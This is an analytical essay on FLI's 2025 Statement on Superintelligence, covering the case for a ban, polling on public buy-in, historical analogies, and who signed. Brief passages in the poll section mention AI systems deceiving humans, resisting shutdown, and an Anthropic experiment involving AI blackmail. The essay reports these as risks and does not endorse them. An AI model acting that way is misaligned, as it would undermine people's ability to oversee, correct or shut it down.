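Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), published three days after the launch, makes two objections that are in tension. The essayist first argues that a ban will never happen, because the leading laboratories ignored FLI's 2023 pause letter and the pressures of money, military ambition and rivalry between states are now even stronger. The essayist then argues that a ban would be a catastrophe, saying that Western research would stop, China would gain a monopoly, and rogue states, terrorists and drug cartels would build superintelligence in secret, so that "only outlaws" would have it.

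Both objections could hold if the second is only a fallback in case the first is wrong. But they make different assumptions about the technology. The essayist says that superintelligence is unstoppable partly because technology giants are spending billions on it. If it takes billions, a drug cartel with leaked code and an underground laboratory is unlikely to build one, which leaves China as the serious concern.

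The essay concerns a ban in the West alone, whereas the Statement does not specify where the prohibition would apply. A worldwide prohibition would not give China a monopoly if China complied. Labenz, who signed, admits on The Cognitive Revolution that a unilateral ban would carry competitive risks that are hard to dismiss, but notes that the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese laboratory, signed too. Tristan Harris, another signatory, cited an agreement between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, which he described as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, as a sign that the two countries can cooperate. The two presidents affirmed in November 2024 only that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrower promise that required little of either side.

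A commenter on Tegmark's post gave a reason to doubt that competition always makes a ban fail. In 2021 China banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, although parents were competing fiercely for university places and each had a strong reason to keep using tutors. According to the commenter's quick search, the number of tutoring businesses and their revenue both fell by about 80%. Some families then hired tutors secretly, often at higher prices, so the ban also produced some of the secrecy that Barak fears. The ban worked because one government had authority over every competitor, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require at least two governments to act together.

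The Mindplex essayist also has a reason to oppose the Statement even if a ban would work. The essayist believes that creating "our superintelligent mind children" is humanity's cosmic duty, and so would feel bound to oppose any ban on superintelligence research. Neither better drafting nor a treaty signed by China would win over someone who holds that view.

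## "Strong public buy-in": the opinion poll and the meaning of consent

The Statement's second condition, "strong public buy-in", drew less criticism than the demand for scientific consensus, but it is at least as hard to turn into a rule.

"Buy-in" is office language for people's willingness to go along with a plan, including one they never asked for. In *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, Dastin wrote for Reuters that the ban would last "until the public demands it", which is a much higher bar. Someone who would allow a safe superintelligence, but would not miss it if nobody built one, has given buy-in but is not demanding the technology.

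FLI has been imprecise about whose buy-in counts. In the press release, Hardin writes that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in and cites a poll of Americans. Anthony Aguirre complains in the same release that AI developers have not been asking humanity whether this is OK, and adds, "We did". FLI had asked 2,000 adults in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. One signatory, in *The perpetual technological cage*, wanted a global consensus because everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. That is a good reason to ask everyone, but the result would depend heavily on the counting method. A worldwide headcount could approve superintelligence even if every American objected, while a rule that every country must agree would let a single country as small as Monaco block it.

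"Strong" is easier to define, because constitutions already set thresholds for broad support. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. It is harder to say how long the support must last, or what happens if people change their minds after the prohibition ends.

### The October 2025 poll

FLI published its poll alongside the Statement. The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, according to its report *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

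The poll described "Superhuman AI" to respondents as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". This is close to the definition in the Statement's context paragraph and stricter than the one in the press release that announced the results. The description gave examples, such as inventing new technologies and outmanoeuvring human organisations. It mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and added that many researchers think such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Respondents also rated six benefits and six risks as reasons for or against development. They had therefore probably thought about the subject for longer than most voters do, but the pollster had chosen the points they considered.

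Bryson Gillette also asked how such AI should be developed and sorted the answers into "not bought in", "ambiguous" and "bought in". FLI based its two best-known figures on this question.

| Answer on superhuman AI | Share of adults | Counted in FLI's 64%? | Counted in Tegmark's 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% | Yes | Yes |
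| Classed as ambiguous | 16% | No | Yes |
| Develop it through normal business processes | About 11% | No | Yes |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | No | No |
| The rest, presumably unsure | About 4% | No | Yes |

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the split of the 64%. Transformer, an AI news site, disclosed that FLI funds its publisher. The 64% is good evidence that most Americans, once they had read the description, did not want superhuman AI built under the conditions of 2025. It is weaker evidence of support for the Statement, although Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that the polling showed "64% agreement on this". People who answered "never" want a permanent ban, not one that ends when the Statement's two conditions are met. People who wanted confirmation of safety were not necessarily asking for a public veto too.

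The split also gives a rough idea of what would happen if scientists did agree. If everyone kept to their answer, the 34% waiting for confirmation would join the 16% already bought in, and half the country would accept superintelligence. If everyone classed as ambiguous or unsure accepted it too, the total would reach 70%. A simple majority would therefore be within reach. A two-thirds majority would require nearly everybody outside the "never" group, and three-quarters would be impossible unless some of that group changed their minds.

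Tegmark's figure is much less solid. He said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible", including people who were unsure and people who would let companies develop superhuman AI in the normal way. Companies in a normal market race each other, so it is odd to count that last group as opponents of a race. FLI also described the 5% as supporters of the status quo, but Bryson Gillette's own classification counted 16% as bought into continued development "under current conditions".

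A separate poll does support Tegmark's broader point that few people want maximum speed. In 2025, Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, asked respondents to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Only 9% chose speed, while 80% chose the rules and 11% were unsure.

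Other answers in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) poll give reason to read any single percentage cautiously. Bryson Gillette asked about several approaches to advanced AI one at a time, so people could support as many as they liked. FLI reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe, so at least 37% must have supported both. Those two positions are compatible if the slow development comes after the pause. But regulation "like software" was also more popular than the pause, even though companies can release most software without permission. Many respondents seem to have approved of almost anything that sounded like oversight.

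Bryson Gillette also reported that people who knew more about AI were more cautious. Among high scorers on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the quiz covered AI's ability to deceive humans and to resist being shut down, and knowing about those abilities is an obvious reason to be cautious. People who described themselves as advanced or expert in AI, however, were more open to unrestricted development, which 46% supported. Whether better-informed people are more willing to consent therefore depends on how a pollster measures knowledge.

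### Seat belts, smallpox and petrol

The LessWrong commenter who would have signed a statement with only the scientific condition did not trust the public with the decision. They had signed the 2023 extinction statement, but decades in California, where voters often decide policy by ballot, had left them sceptical of direct democracy. In the comments on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, they listed clearly good things that people had once broadly opposed, including the smallpox vaccine, seat belts, cars, microwave ovens and unleaded petrol. They thought the world would be "massively worse off" if it had only ever done what people wanted.

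Seat belts are a fair example. Massachusetts began requiring drivers to wear them in 1986, but voters repealed the law that November. The legislature passed a new one in 1994, and voters kept it. By the commenter's standard, the public took eight years to get the question right.

However, those voters objected to a legal duty to wear seat belts, not to the manufacture of seat belts. Much of the resistance to the smallpox vaccine was also to compulsion. England made vaccination compulsory for infants in 1853, and tens of thousands of people marched against the requirement in Leicester in 1885, but by then many parents had been choosing the vaccine for decades. Superintelligence is more like a compulsory measure, because nobody could opt out of living in a world that contained it. Public consent therefore matters more than it does for a product people can decline to buy.

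The history of leaded petrol partly undermines the commenter's argument. In October 1924, five workers died after exposure to a new lead additive at a refinery in New Jersey, and New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. In January 1926, a committee of scientists appointed by the US Surgeon General reported that there were no good grounds for prohibiting its sale. Leaded petrol spread around the world, and the United States did not begin to phase it out until the 1970s. The frightened public was closer to the truth than the experts. If ending the bans had required strong public buy-in as well as scientific approval, they might have lasted longer and spared many children from lead poisoning.

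The Statement requires both conditions, so an over-enthusiastic public could not end the prohibition alone. The commenter's worry is therefore that the public will refuse something good. How much that matters depends on how good a safe superintelligence would be. For someone who expects it to cure most diseases, each year of mistaken refusal would mean millions of preventable deaths.

### Whether any technology has met both conditions

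The reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter who doubted that any technology had ever met both conditions went further than the commenter, suspecting that the conditions were an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. The reader also thought that every new technology had set off a moral panic.

A technology can have strong public buy-in even if some people respond to it with moral panic, and at least one came close to meeting the statement's two conditions of scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in. Jonas Salk developed his polio vaccine with money from the March of Dimes, a charity that raised small donations from millions of Americans. In 1954 parents let about 1.8 million children take part in a trial of the vaccine. When scientists announced in April 1955 that it was safe and effective, church bells rang and the government licensed it the same day.

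The polio vaccine is an imperfect comparison, since scientists agreed that it was safe only after researchers had made and tested it, while the Statement calls for agreement before development. Within weeks of the vaccine's release, batches from Cutter Laboratories, one of the manufacturers, were found to contain live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Officials suspended the programme, tightened the checks and restarted it, and most parents came back. The public does sometimes embrace a new technology in advance, but a careless company can still cause harm after both the public and scientists have approved.

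### Consent without a referendum

Another LessWrong user replied to the commenter that the Statement does not require direct democracy, only "some mechanism by which humanity at large has some collective say". The commenter accepted that the text does not require it, but thought a vote or poll was the most likely way to find out what people want.

A vote can be a poor measure of public buy-in. In November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to switch on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. The no side won with 50.5%, and the plant never opened. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people presumably voted against him rather than the reactor.

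The commenter preferred representative democracy. But if an ordinary legislative vote counted as strong public buy-in, the condition would add almost nothing, because a democratic government would usually need such a vote to repeal a prohibition anyway. To have any effect, the condition has to require more, such as a supermajority or some other way of consulting the public.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, consulted the public differently in 1976, a year after the Asilomar meeting, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research. The city council imposed a moratorium and asked a small panel of residents, chaired by a heating-oil dealer, to study the question. The panel questioned scientists on both sides for months. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed. The residents had time to learn about the issue, which poll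 respondents rarely get, and they did not simply defer to the loudest experts. Their recommendation covered only one city and one modest laboratory, though, and it is unclear whether billions of people would accept a panel's verdict on superintelligence.

The same LessWrong user argued for asking the public even after scientists are satisfied, because people might still have "all kinds of valid reasons" to want or not want superintelligence once the risk of extinction is gone. In FLI's poll, conducted by Bryson Gillette, 58% of adults called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, but 22% called it a bad one. An AI researcher can say whether a system is likely to do this safely, but has no special authority on whether people should live forever. The commenter's examples don't rebut this point, because most are cases where the public misjudged facts about safety.

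### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Later polls mostly show a public that wants AI slower and under control. Fewer people want it stopped.

| Pollster and date | Result |
|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, May 2026 | 71% say AI is moving too fast |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% say companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled |
| CBS News, September 2026 | Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it |
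| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 73% are concerned about a threat to human survival |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 58% oppose companies building superintelligent AI |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The Economist/YouGov figure comes from Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The CBS result, from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), fits badly with a campaign for prohibition. However, slowing AI in general and banning superintelligence are different policies, and a person could want both.

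Bryson Gillette, the firm that FLI had used, asked the most direct question about superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the firm surveyed 1,000 registered voters, of whom 58% opposed building a superintelligence and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over one. The six-point gap between that 58% and FLI's 64% does not show that opposition has softened, because the later survey covered registered voters instead of all adults, and asked whether they opposed companies building the technology instead of when it should be built.

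The wording of a poll question makes a large difference to the result. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes an earlier survey for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. Its headline adds "from ever being achieved". In FLI's poll, where people could choose to wait for safety, only 30% chose "never". *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), also from the AI Policy Institute, surveyed 1,007 likely voters and found that they preferred required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban. Yet 82% of them agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI before they can show that they can control it. The institute acknowledges that the size of the majority depends on the question.

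Polls also disagree about how much the risk of extinction matters to people. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety. The group found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. This ranking doesn't necessarily contradict the 73% in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), since someone can worry about human survival and still worry more about their job. Quinnipiac also found people much more worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

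FLI's summary correctly lists extinction among the top reasons respondents gave against superhuman AI, but the margin was small. 66% called extinction a good reason not to develop the technology, and 61% said the same of the lowest-rated of the six risks. Because respondents rated all six almost equally, the order means little, and Seismic's ranking is probably better evidence of what people care about most.

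If so, scientific agreement on safety might win less public support than FLI's 34% suggests. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many want the government to prioritise protecting workers. A superintelligence that obeyed every instruction could still take a truck driver's job, so a solution to the control problem would give him no reason to support building it.

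### Whether opinion is stable enough

Comparisons over time are difficult for the same reason. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 19% were uncertain. In an AI Policy Institute poll that same year, 72% preferred to slow AI down. In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 64% thought development was too fast. The 23-point difference between the two 2023 polls is larger than the apparent 15-point rise from the AIMS survey to the AP-NORC poll.

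Although the numbers have varied, more Americans still want AI development to go slower than faster, as they did in 2023. Quinnipiac University found in March 2026 that Americans were using AI more while their views of it grew more negative. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less positive after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Young adults had been over-represented among supporters of superhuman AI in FLI's poll, so the Statement's condition of "strong public buy-in" may have become harder to meet in its first year.

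Opinion could also move the other way, and both sides are spending money to influence it. The Inquirer reports that FLI has funded 30 projects to produce AI safety content, and that its application form mentions plans to spend $100,000 a month. One video-maker, Drew Spartz, told the paper that a video on an Anthropic experiment reached 10 million views after he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title. Political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI are campaigning against what they call "doomers". Daniel Kokotajlo remembers people at OpenAI saying, "We need to sell the public on AGI". If public buy-in became a legal condition, AI companies would have a much stronger reason to persuade the public, and AI systems short of superintelligence might be very good at helping them.

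A campaign would only have to succeed once, because people might not get a second vote on superintelligence after somebody had built it. Massachusetts, by contrast, could reverse its position on seat belts and later return to it. Sweden's parliament normally has to approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. A similar rule for lifting the prohibition would prevent a brief surge of enthusiasm from being enough, though it would also lengthen the delay that worried the LessWrong commenter.

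## Who signed and who declined: celebrities, religious leaders, the populist right and AI companies

Tens of thousands of people signed the Statement, but it got noticed because of a few dozen famous signatories. FLI recruited them from groups that rarely sign anything together and presented their variety as part of the news. Critics saw that variety as a reason to doubt that the signatories had agreed on much.

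### The names

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell gave the list most of its authority on AI. Hinton and Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, and Russell co-wrote the field's standard textbook. FLI also advertised five Nobel laureates. Besides Hinton, Hardin names the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, and Beatrice Fihn. Fihn accepted the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which she ran at the time, but did not win it herself.

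The celebrities who signed included Prince Harry and Meghan, Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and the musicians will.i.am and Grimes. Some had links to AI. O'Brien (2025) notes in the Associated Press (AP) report *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* that will.i.am had embraced AI for making music. Gordon-Levitt is married to Tasha McCauley, who sat on the OpenAI board that briefly dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

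The publicity featured three religious leaders. Paolo Benanti is a Franciscan friar who advises the Pope on AI, and Walter Kim was president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Johnnie Moore, another evangelical, was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, according to Transformer. Signatories from the populist right included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster. Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, also signed, as did Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser.

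### What the press led with

thezvi recorded the order of names on the Statement's front page. Bengio, Hinton and Russell came first. Bannon and Beck were sixth and seventh, and Prince Harry was not in the first ten.

News coverage gave prominence to celebrities and figures from the populist right. O'Brien's AP story opens with Harry and Meghan, and Dastin's Reuters story opens with Bannon and Beck. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) ran pictures of Harry, will.i.am and Bannon. The Independent and Gizmodo emphasized the unlikely combination of signatories in their headlines, *Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Will.i.am join unlikely alliance* and *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*.

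| Report | People in the headline | Where AI scientists appear |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien, as Fortune ran it | Harry, Meghan, Bannon, Wozniak | Named after Harry and Meghan |
| Dastin | "Right-wing media figures, tech pioneers" | Hinton and Bengio named in the second sentence |
| Bloomberg | Harry, Hinton | Hinton named in the first sentence |
| Gizmodo | Harry, Bannon | Named partway down |
| Semafor | None | None named |
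| Transformer | Meghan, Bannon, the Pope's AI adviser | None named |

Transformer is a specialist site whose readers would all know who Hinton is, and even it left him out.

O'Brien's AP story quotes the whole Statement and most of the context paragraph, and CBS News carried the same text. Shorter reports tended to keep the names and cut the wording. Semafor describes a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence but mentions neither condition for lifting it, so a reader would reasonably assume that Harry and Bannon wanted a permanent ban.

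Dastin related the list to Republican politics, writing that Bannon's support reflected "potentially growing AI unease among the populist right" while people with ties to Silicon Valley held influential posts under Trump. He did not mention Rice or Mullen, so his Reuters article made the signatories seem further to the right than they were.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had invited coverage of who signed. O'Brien reports that the organisers wanted Bannon's and Beck's signatures to appeal to Trump's movement. In its newsletter, FLI asked who would have predicted that Bannon and Rice would sign the same letter. Tegmark told O'Brien that earlier arguments about AI had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds", and he was pleased that the criticism had gone mainstream. The 2023 extinction statement had made news because people building AI, including company chief executives, signed it. None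 of those chief executives signed the 2025 statement, so FLI needed another way to interest editors.

### Fame and expertise

Few critics have published the obvious complaint that Prince Harry has no special knowledge of AI, and no prominent critic seems to have based an argument on it. Gizmodo called the signatories a "ragtag group", but its article is broadly sympathetic to them.

The complaint is correct but limited. A celebrity's signature is not evidence that superintelligence would be dangerous or that scientists could not control it. Wilczek's and Mather's signatures are only slightly better evidence, since their prizes were for work on quarks and the early universe. Nearly all of the list's evidence about the technical risk comes from the AI researchers who signed.

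But the Statement also calls for public buy-in, and Hinton has no more authority than Fry on whether the public should have a veto. Some of the non-scientists have relevant expertise. Benanti teaches the ethics of technology and has served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Fihn's campaign helped persuade 122 states to adopt a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons in 2017, which is closer to what the Statement calls for than anything Hinton has done.

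No state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty. Its supporters hoped that it would stigmatise the weapons anyway, and Tegmark seems to have a similar plan. He told O'Brien that it was important to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in. Stigma depends on what millions of people consider shameful, and celebrities can reach the majority who will never read a paper by Bengio.

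### Bannon and Beck

Hardin's press release calls Bannon and Beck "leading media voices", though neither is among the eleven signatories it quotes. Bannon had served four months in prison the year before for contempt of Congress, so some people who agreed with the Statement might well have disliked seeing FLI promote him.

Critics could fear that FLI was making Bannon respectable, or that Bannon would tie the cause to his own politics, but few have criticized his signature directly. The closest criticism comes from the left and is broader. In *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy*, Maréchal (2026) complained that too many tech policy professionals were evaluating proposals without regard to the wider political context under Trump. By that reasoning, a well-worded statement would not justify an alliance with someone who helped Trump to power.

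Maréchal was later a guest on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who think talk of superintelligence mostly serves the companies selling AI. The episode was about a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted with Tegmark as a speaker. The show notes call the panel part of "Bernie's descent into doomerism". These critics worried that Sanders was making Tegmark respectable.

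Bannon already had a popular podcast and a following among Trump's supporters, so his signature probably helped FLI more than it helped him. He also seems to have been sincere. Salon's *Summoning the demon Steve Bannon stokes fear of an AI apocalypse* (2025) quotes him, four months before the launch, calling AI leaders including Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman "the four horsemen of the apocalypse".

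The political worry is more serious. Dean Ball had been warning people who work on AI bills about negative polarisation, in which people come to oppose an idea because their opponents support it. thezvi praised him for the warning, but did not accept that people who fear superintelligence should therefore keep quiet. Having both Bannon and Rice on the list offers some protection against this, since neither party can easily treat the idea as the other's, though it offers less when a report names only Bannon.

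FLI's populism may also have put off people inside the companies. One signatory, commenting on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, wrote that an FLI email the next day had said "Let's take our future back from Big Tech", and thought this might alienate undecided employees of large technology firms.

The alliance between left and right predated the Statement. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives and Bannon opposed a proposal in Trump's 2025 budget bill to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter in May 2026 asking the president to test and approve the most powerful models before release. This is close to the pre-approval regime that Tegmark defended against Ball. The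 prevailing view inside the White House was still against such a regime, so FLI had helped to win over a vocal faction of Trump's movement but not the people running the government.

### One sentence, several reasons

A journalist asked Tegmark what Steve Bannon had in common with Susan Rice, Chinese researchers and the clergy. He told her, "They're all human", and compared superintelligence to an alien fleet that everyone would unite to fight.

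In his debate with Ball, transcribed by The Cognitive Revolution, he said he had asked many of the first signatories why they were signing, and that their reasons differed by group. The last column below shows how each reason would change if scientists learned to build a superintelligence that reliably did what its owner wanted.

| Group | Reason, by Tegmark's account | Would reliable control remove it? |
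|---|---|---|
| Security officials such as Mullen | Losing control to an AI is a national security threat | Mostly, if a friendly government had the control |
| Bannon and other conservatives | Workers would depend on handouts, and a basic income from the state looks like socialism | No |
| The left | A tiny group in San Francisco would hold more power than anyone in history | No, and it could make this worse |
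| Faith leaders | Superintelligence would harm human dignity, and its builders joke about making a god | Probably not |

Tegmark gave Sanders as his example from the left, but Hardin does not list Sanders among the notable signatories. Tegmark may have been describing people who share the concern, whether or not they signed.

On this account, the Statement's first condition would satisfy only the security officials. The other groups would have to rely on the second condition, public buy-in, and most of them would have had much less reason to sign without it.

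The signatories' published comments do not divide neatly into religious and secular arguments. Moore objected to machines that "nobody knows how to control", and Kim also wrote about control, but neither mentioned a rival god. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, sounded more religious, warning of human hubris and "power without moral restraint".

Several signatories also went beyond the Statement in their comments, saying that they wanted useful AI tools and thought superintelligence unnecessary. But Moore and Harari both called superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and Moore and Gordon-Levitt both wanted AI tools that "help cure diseases". The repeated phrases suggest that FLI had proposed some of the language, or at least that the signatories had read the same material first. The comments are therefore weaker evidence of agreement than the same number of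 independent comments would be.

Ball predicted that many signatories had "a much more nebulous set of concerns" than Tegmark, and suggested that this helped explain the Statement's wording. He concluded from the mix of signatories that the scope creep he worried about would be more likely if a regulator had to satisfy everyone with vague fears who had signed a vague text.

Tegmark agreed that the concerns were varied. But varied concerns need not be vague, and most of those he listed are quite specific. Bannon's supposed objection to workers living on handouts is at least as clear as the fear of losing control. Ball's prediction about regulation may still be right, for a slightly different reason. If each group wants one specific item on the regulator's list, the groups can trade support until the list contains all of them. Bannon's letter of May 2026 is slight evidence against this, since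 it concerned only the most powerful models.

An agreement on words alone can be useful. When UNESCO consulted philosophers about human rights in 1947, one reportedly said that they agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights the next year with no votes against. Turning it into binding law took until 1966 and required two treaties, because Western and communist governments disagreed about which rights mattered most. The United States has still not ratified the one on economic and social rights. A coalition that includes Bannon and the left might similarly disagree when someone has to decide who would own a safe superintelligence.

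For now neither condition is met, and all four groups want the same thing. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. That breadth is decent evidence that a prohibition could win votes from both parties, which matters because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. It adds little to the evidence about danger, because the signatories didn't all form their views independently. Bannon's alarm came partly from listening to Amodei and Altman. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted of a later FLI coalition that the movement's new allies did not necessarily share its most extreme fears.

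Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everybody. According to thezvi, he would have written a different statement but signed this one to avoid "the narcissism of small differences", Freud's phrase for the way similar people quarrel over details. If everyone insisted on their own wording, each version would have only one signature. However, a reader of the list cannot tell who had reservations, or how large they were.

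### The chief executives

Tegmark wrote to the heads of all the major American AI developers, but told O'Brien he did not expect them to sign. He said he empathised with them because they were "so stuck in this race to the bottom" that they felt unable to stop.

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis had signed the extinction statement, but the Statement on Superintelligence called for prohibiting what their companies were trying to build. Their signatures would not have been strong evidence that they intended to stop, since Elon Musk had signed FLI's pause letter in 2023 while quietly founding his own AI company.

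Gizmodo noticed that FLI's website for the Statement quoted Altman, Amodei, Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and the White House adviser David Sacks, none of whom had signed. In 2015 Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Such quotations help FLI argue that the people building AI see the danger themselves, but a visitor skimming the site could mistake the people quoted for supporters of the Statement.

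A LessWrong post, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, argues that the company heads' refusal to sign is inconsistent with their own remarks. Musk and Hassabis have said they would slow down if they could, and Amodei has said he wishes there were more time. The post says there is "not much daylight" between these remarks and the Statement, calls the leaders' certainty that coordination is impossible "an awfully convenient belief", and urges employees to press their leaders to sign.

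The argument makes one good point, which is that a chief executive could sign without promising to stop first. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, but a prohibition would bind them too. Someone who would slow down if everyone else did therefore has a reason to want one. The head of China's Zhipu AI did sign.

The post understates the difference between wanting more time and supporting the statement. Someone can want another two or three years without wanting to wait for broad scientific consensus and then public support. A chief executive might also believe that a prohibition would hold in America but fail in China, or might not want to tell investors that the company's main goal should be illegal. Tegmark does not report what reasons the executives gave him, if any.

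In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark invited AI company employees who were worried about their careers to email him a conditional promise to sign if a certain number of colleagues did. For example, six people at one company might each promise to sign if five others did, without knowing about one another. Tegmark would see that all six conditions were met and could publish the names together. None of them would have to sign alone, but all six would have to trust him with a secret that could damage their careers.

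### Camp A and Camp B

The same post divides the AI safety community into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members typically argue that superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, China, weak regulation or "Moloch" (competition that leaves everyone worse off), so their own company or country should get there first. Camp B does not want to race because the result might be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal. Tegmark says Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to favour binding safety standards.

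Tegmark wrote that the 2025 Statement, unlike the extinction statement, "conveniently separates the two groups", and that one of its key goals was to make the public aware of the difference. The statement was therefore meant to unite Bannon and Rice and also to separate Tegmark from Amodei. These aims are compatible, but the press release mentions only the first.

Whether someone signed is only a rough guide to their views. Boaz Barak declined because of the wording but still thought that AI needed thoughtful regulation. A commenter who leaned towards Camp A gave another reason for not signing such texts. With Russia at war in Europe and China threatening Taiwan, this commenter found calls for a multinational ban unconvincing unless they came with the sort of practical detail found in nuclear arms treaties. A member of the campaign group PauseAI pointed out that an Anthropic employee could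 reasonably sign without wanting to join either camp, and wanted to cooperate with that person rather than stay apart.

Many commenters disliked being asked to pick a side. Raemon, a LessWrong user, accepted that the disagreement was real and important but thought the title encouraged people to think as members of a faction. Another user cited climate change in the United States, where many people became more doubtful even as the evidence grew, because the question had become part of their political identity. This user wrote that the cautious side had better arguments but fewer people, so it would do better in a discussion than in a fight. Someone else replied that most countries had not polarised over climate and that the comparison relied too heavily on American politics.

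Defenders of the post thought politeness had been hiding a conflict. One said that Tegmark was breaking up a "conflationary alliance", in which people with opposed aims appear allied because they use the same words. The phrase "AI safety" had covered both those trying to prevent superintelligence and those trying to build it. Another user, TsviBT, said that treating Camp A's position as merely a nuanced view was like treating statisticians' denial that smoking causes cancer as one.

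The two camps also leave out people who want to try both approaches. One commenter proposed a Group C, made up of people who are unsure whether anyone can stop the race or make superintelligence safe while it continues, and so want to fund both efforts. TsviBT called this group "fake", later explaining that almost nobody with money or influence behaves that way. Another commenter replied that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, supports both technical research and efforts that could lead to international agreements.

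*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark on LessWrong, argues more carefully that two approaches are compatible. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make things go as well as possible if the race continues. Suppose a researcher thinks coordination has a 10% chance of working, and that superintelligence has a 95% chance of turning out well after a halt but only 70% after a race. Pursuing Plan 1 raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 70% to 72.5%. If safety work under Plan 2 also raises the odds after a race to 75%, the total rises to 77%. The researcher therefore has reason to support both plans, even while thinking Plan 1 will probably fail.

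The post's writer is pessimistic about making superintelligence safe and thinks most people should sign the Statement despite its faults. The writer estimates that Plan 2 already gets far more money than Plan 1, so even people who prefer Plan 2 could do more good by backing Plan 1. The writer objects to Tegmark's tactics because some people work on Plan 2 sincerely, while others want to be the ones who build superintelligence and have found a flattering reason to do it. If the sincere ones are asked which side they are on, they may side with their colleagues, and Plan 1 would lose the supporters it could most easily have won.

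A small poll suggests that sorting people into two camps describes individual opinion poorly. Someone who cross-posted *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* to the forum of effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work, complained that most of the movement was in Camp A. A reply cited a poll of forum users with 39 votes. Five wanted AGI never to be built, ten wanted a pause now, and eight wanted one if AI crossed some threshold. Twelve preferred other regulation, two were neutral, and only two wanted to speed up AI in a safe American laboratory. The cross-poster welcomed the result but replied that the voters included no large donors and no representatives of the main funders, whose money would decide what the movement did.

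## Two later documents that spell the demand out

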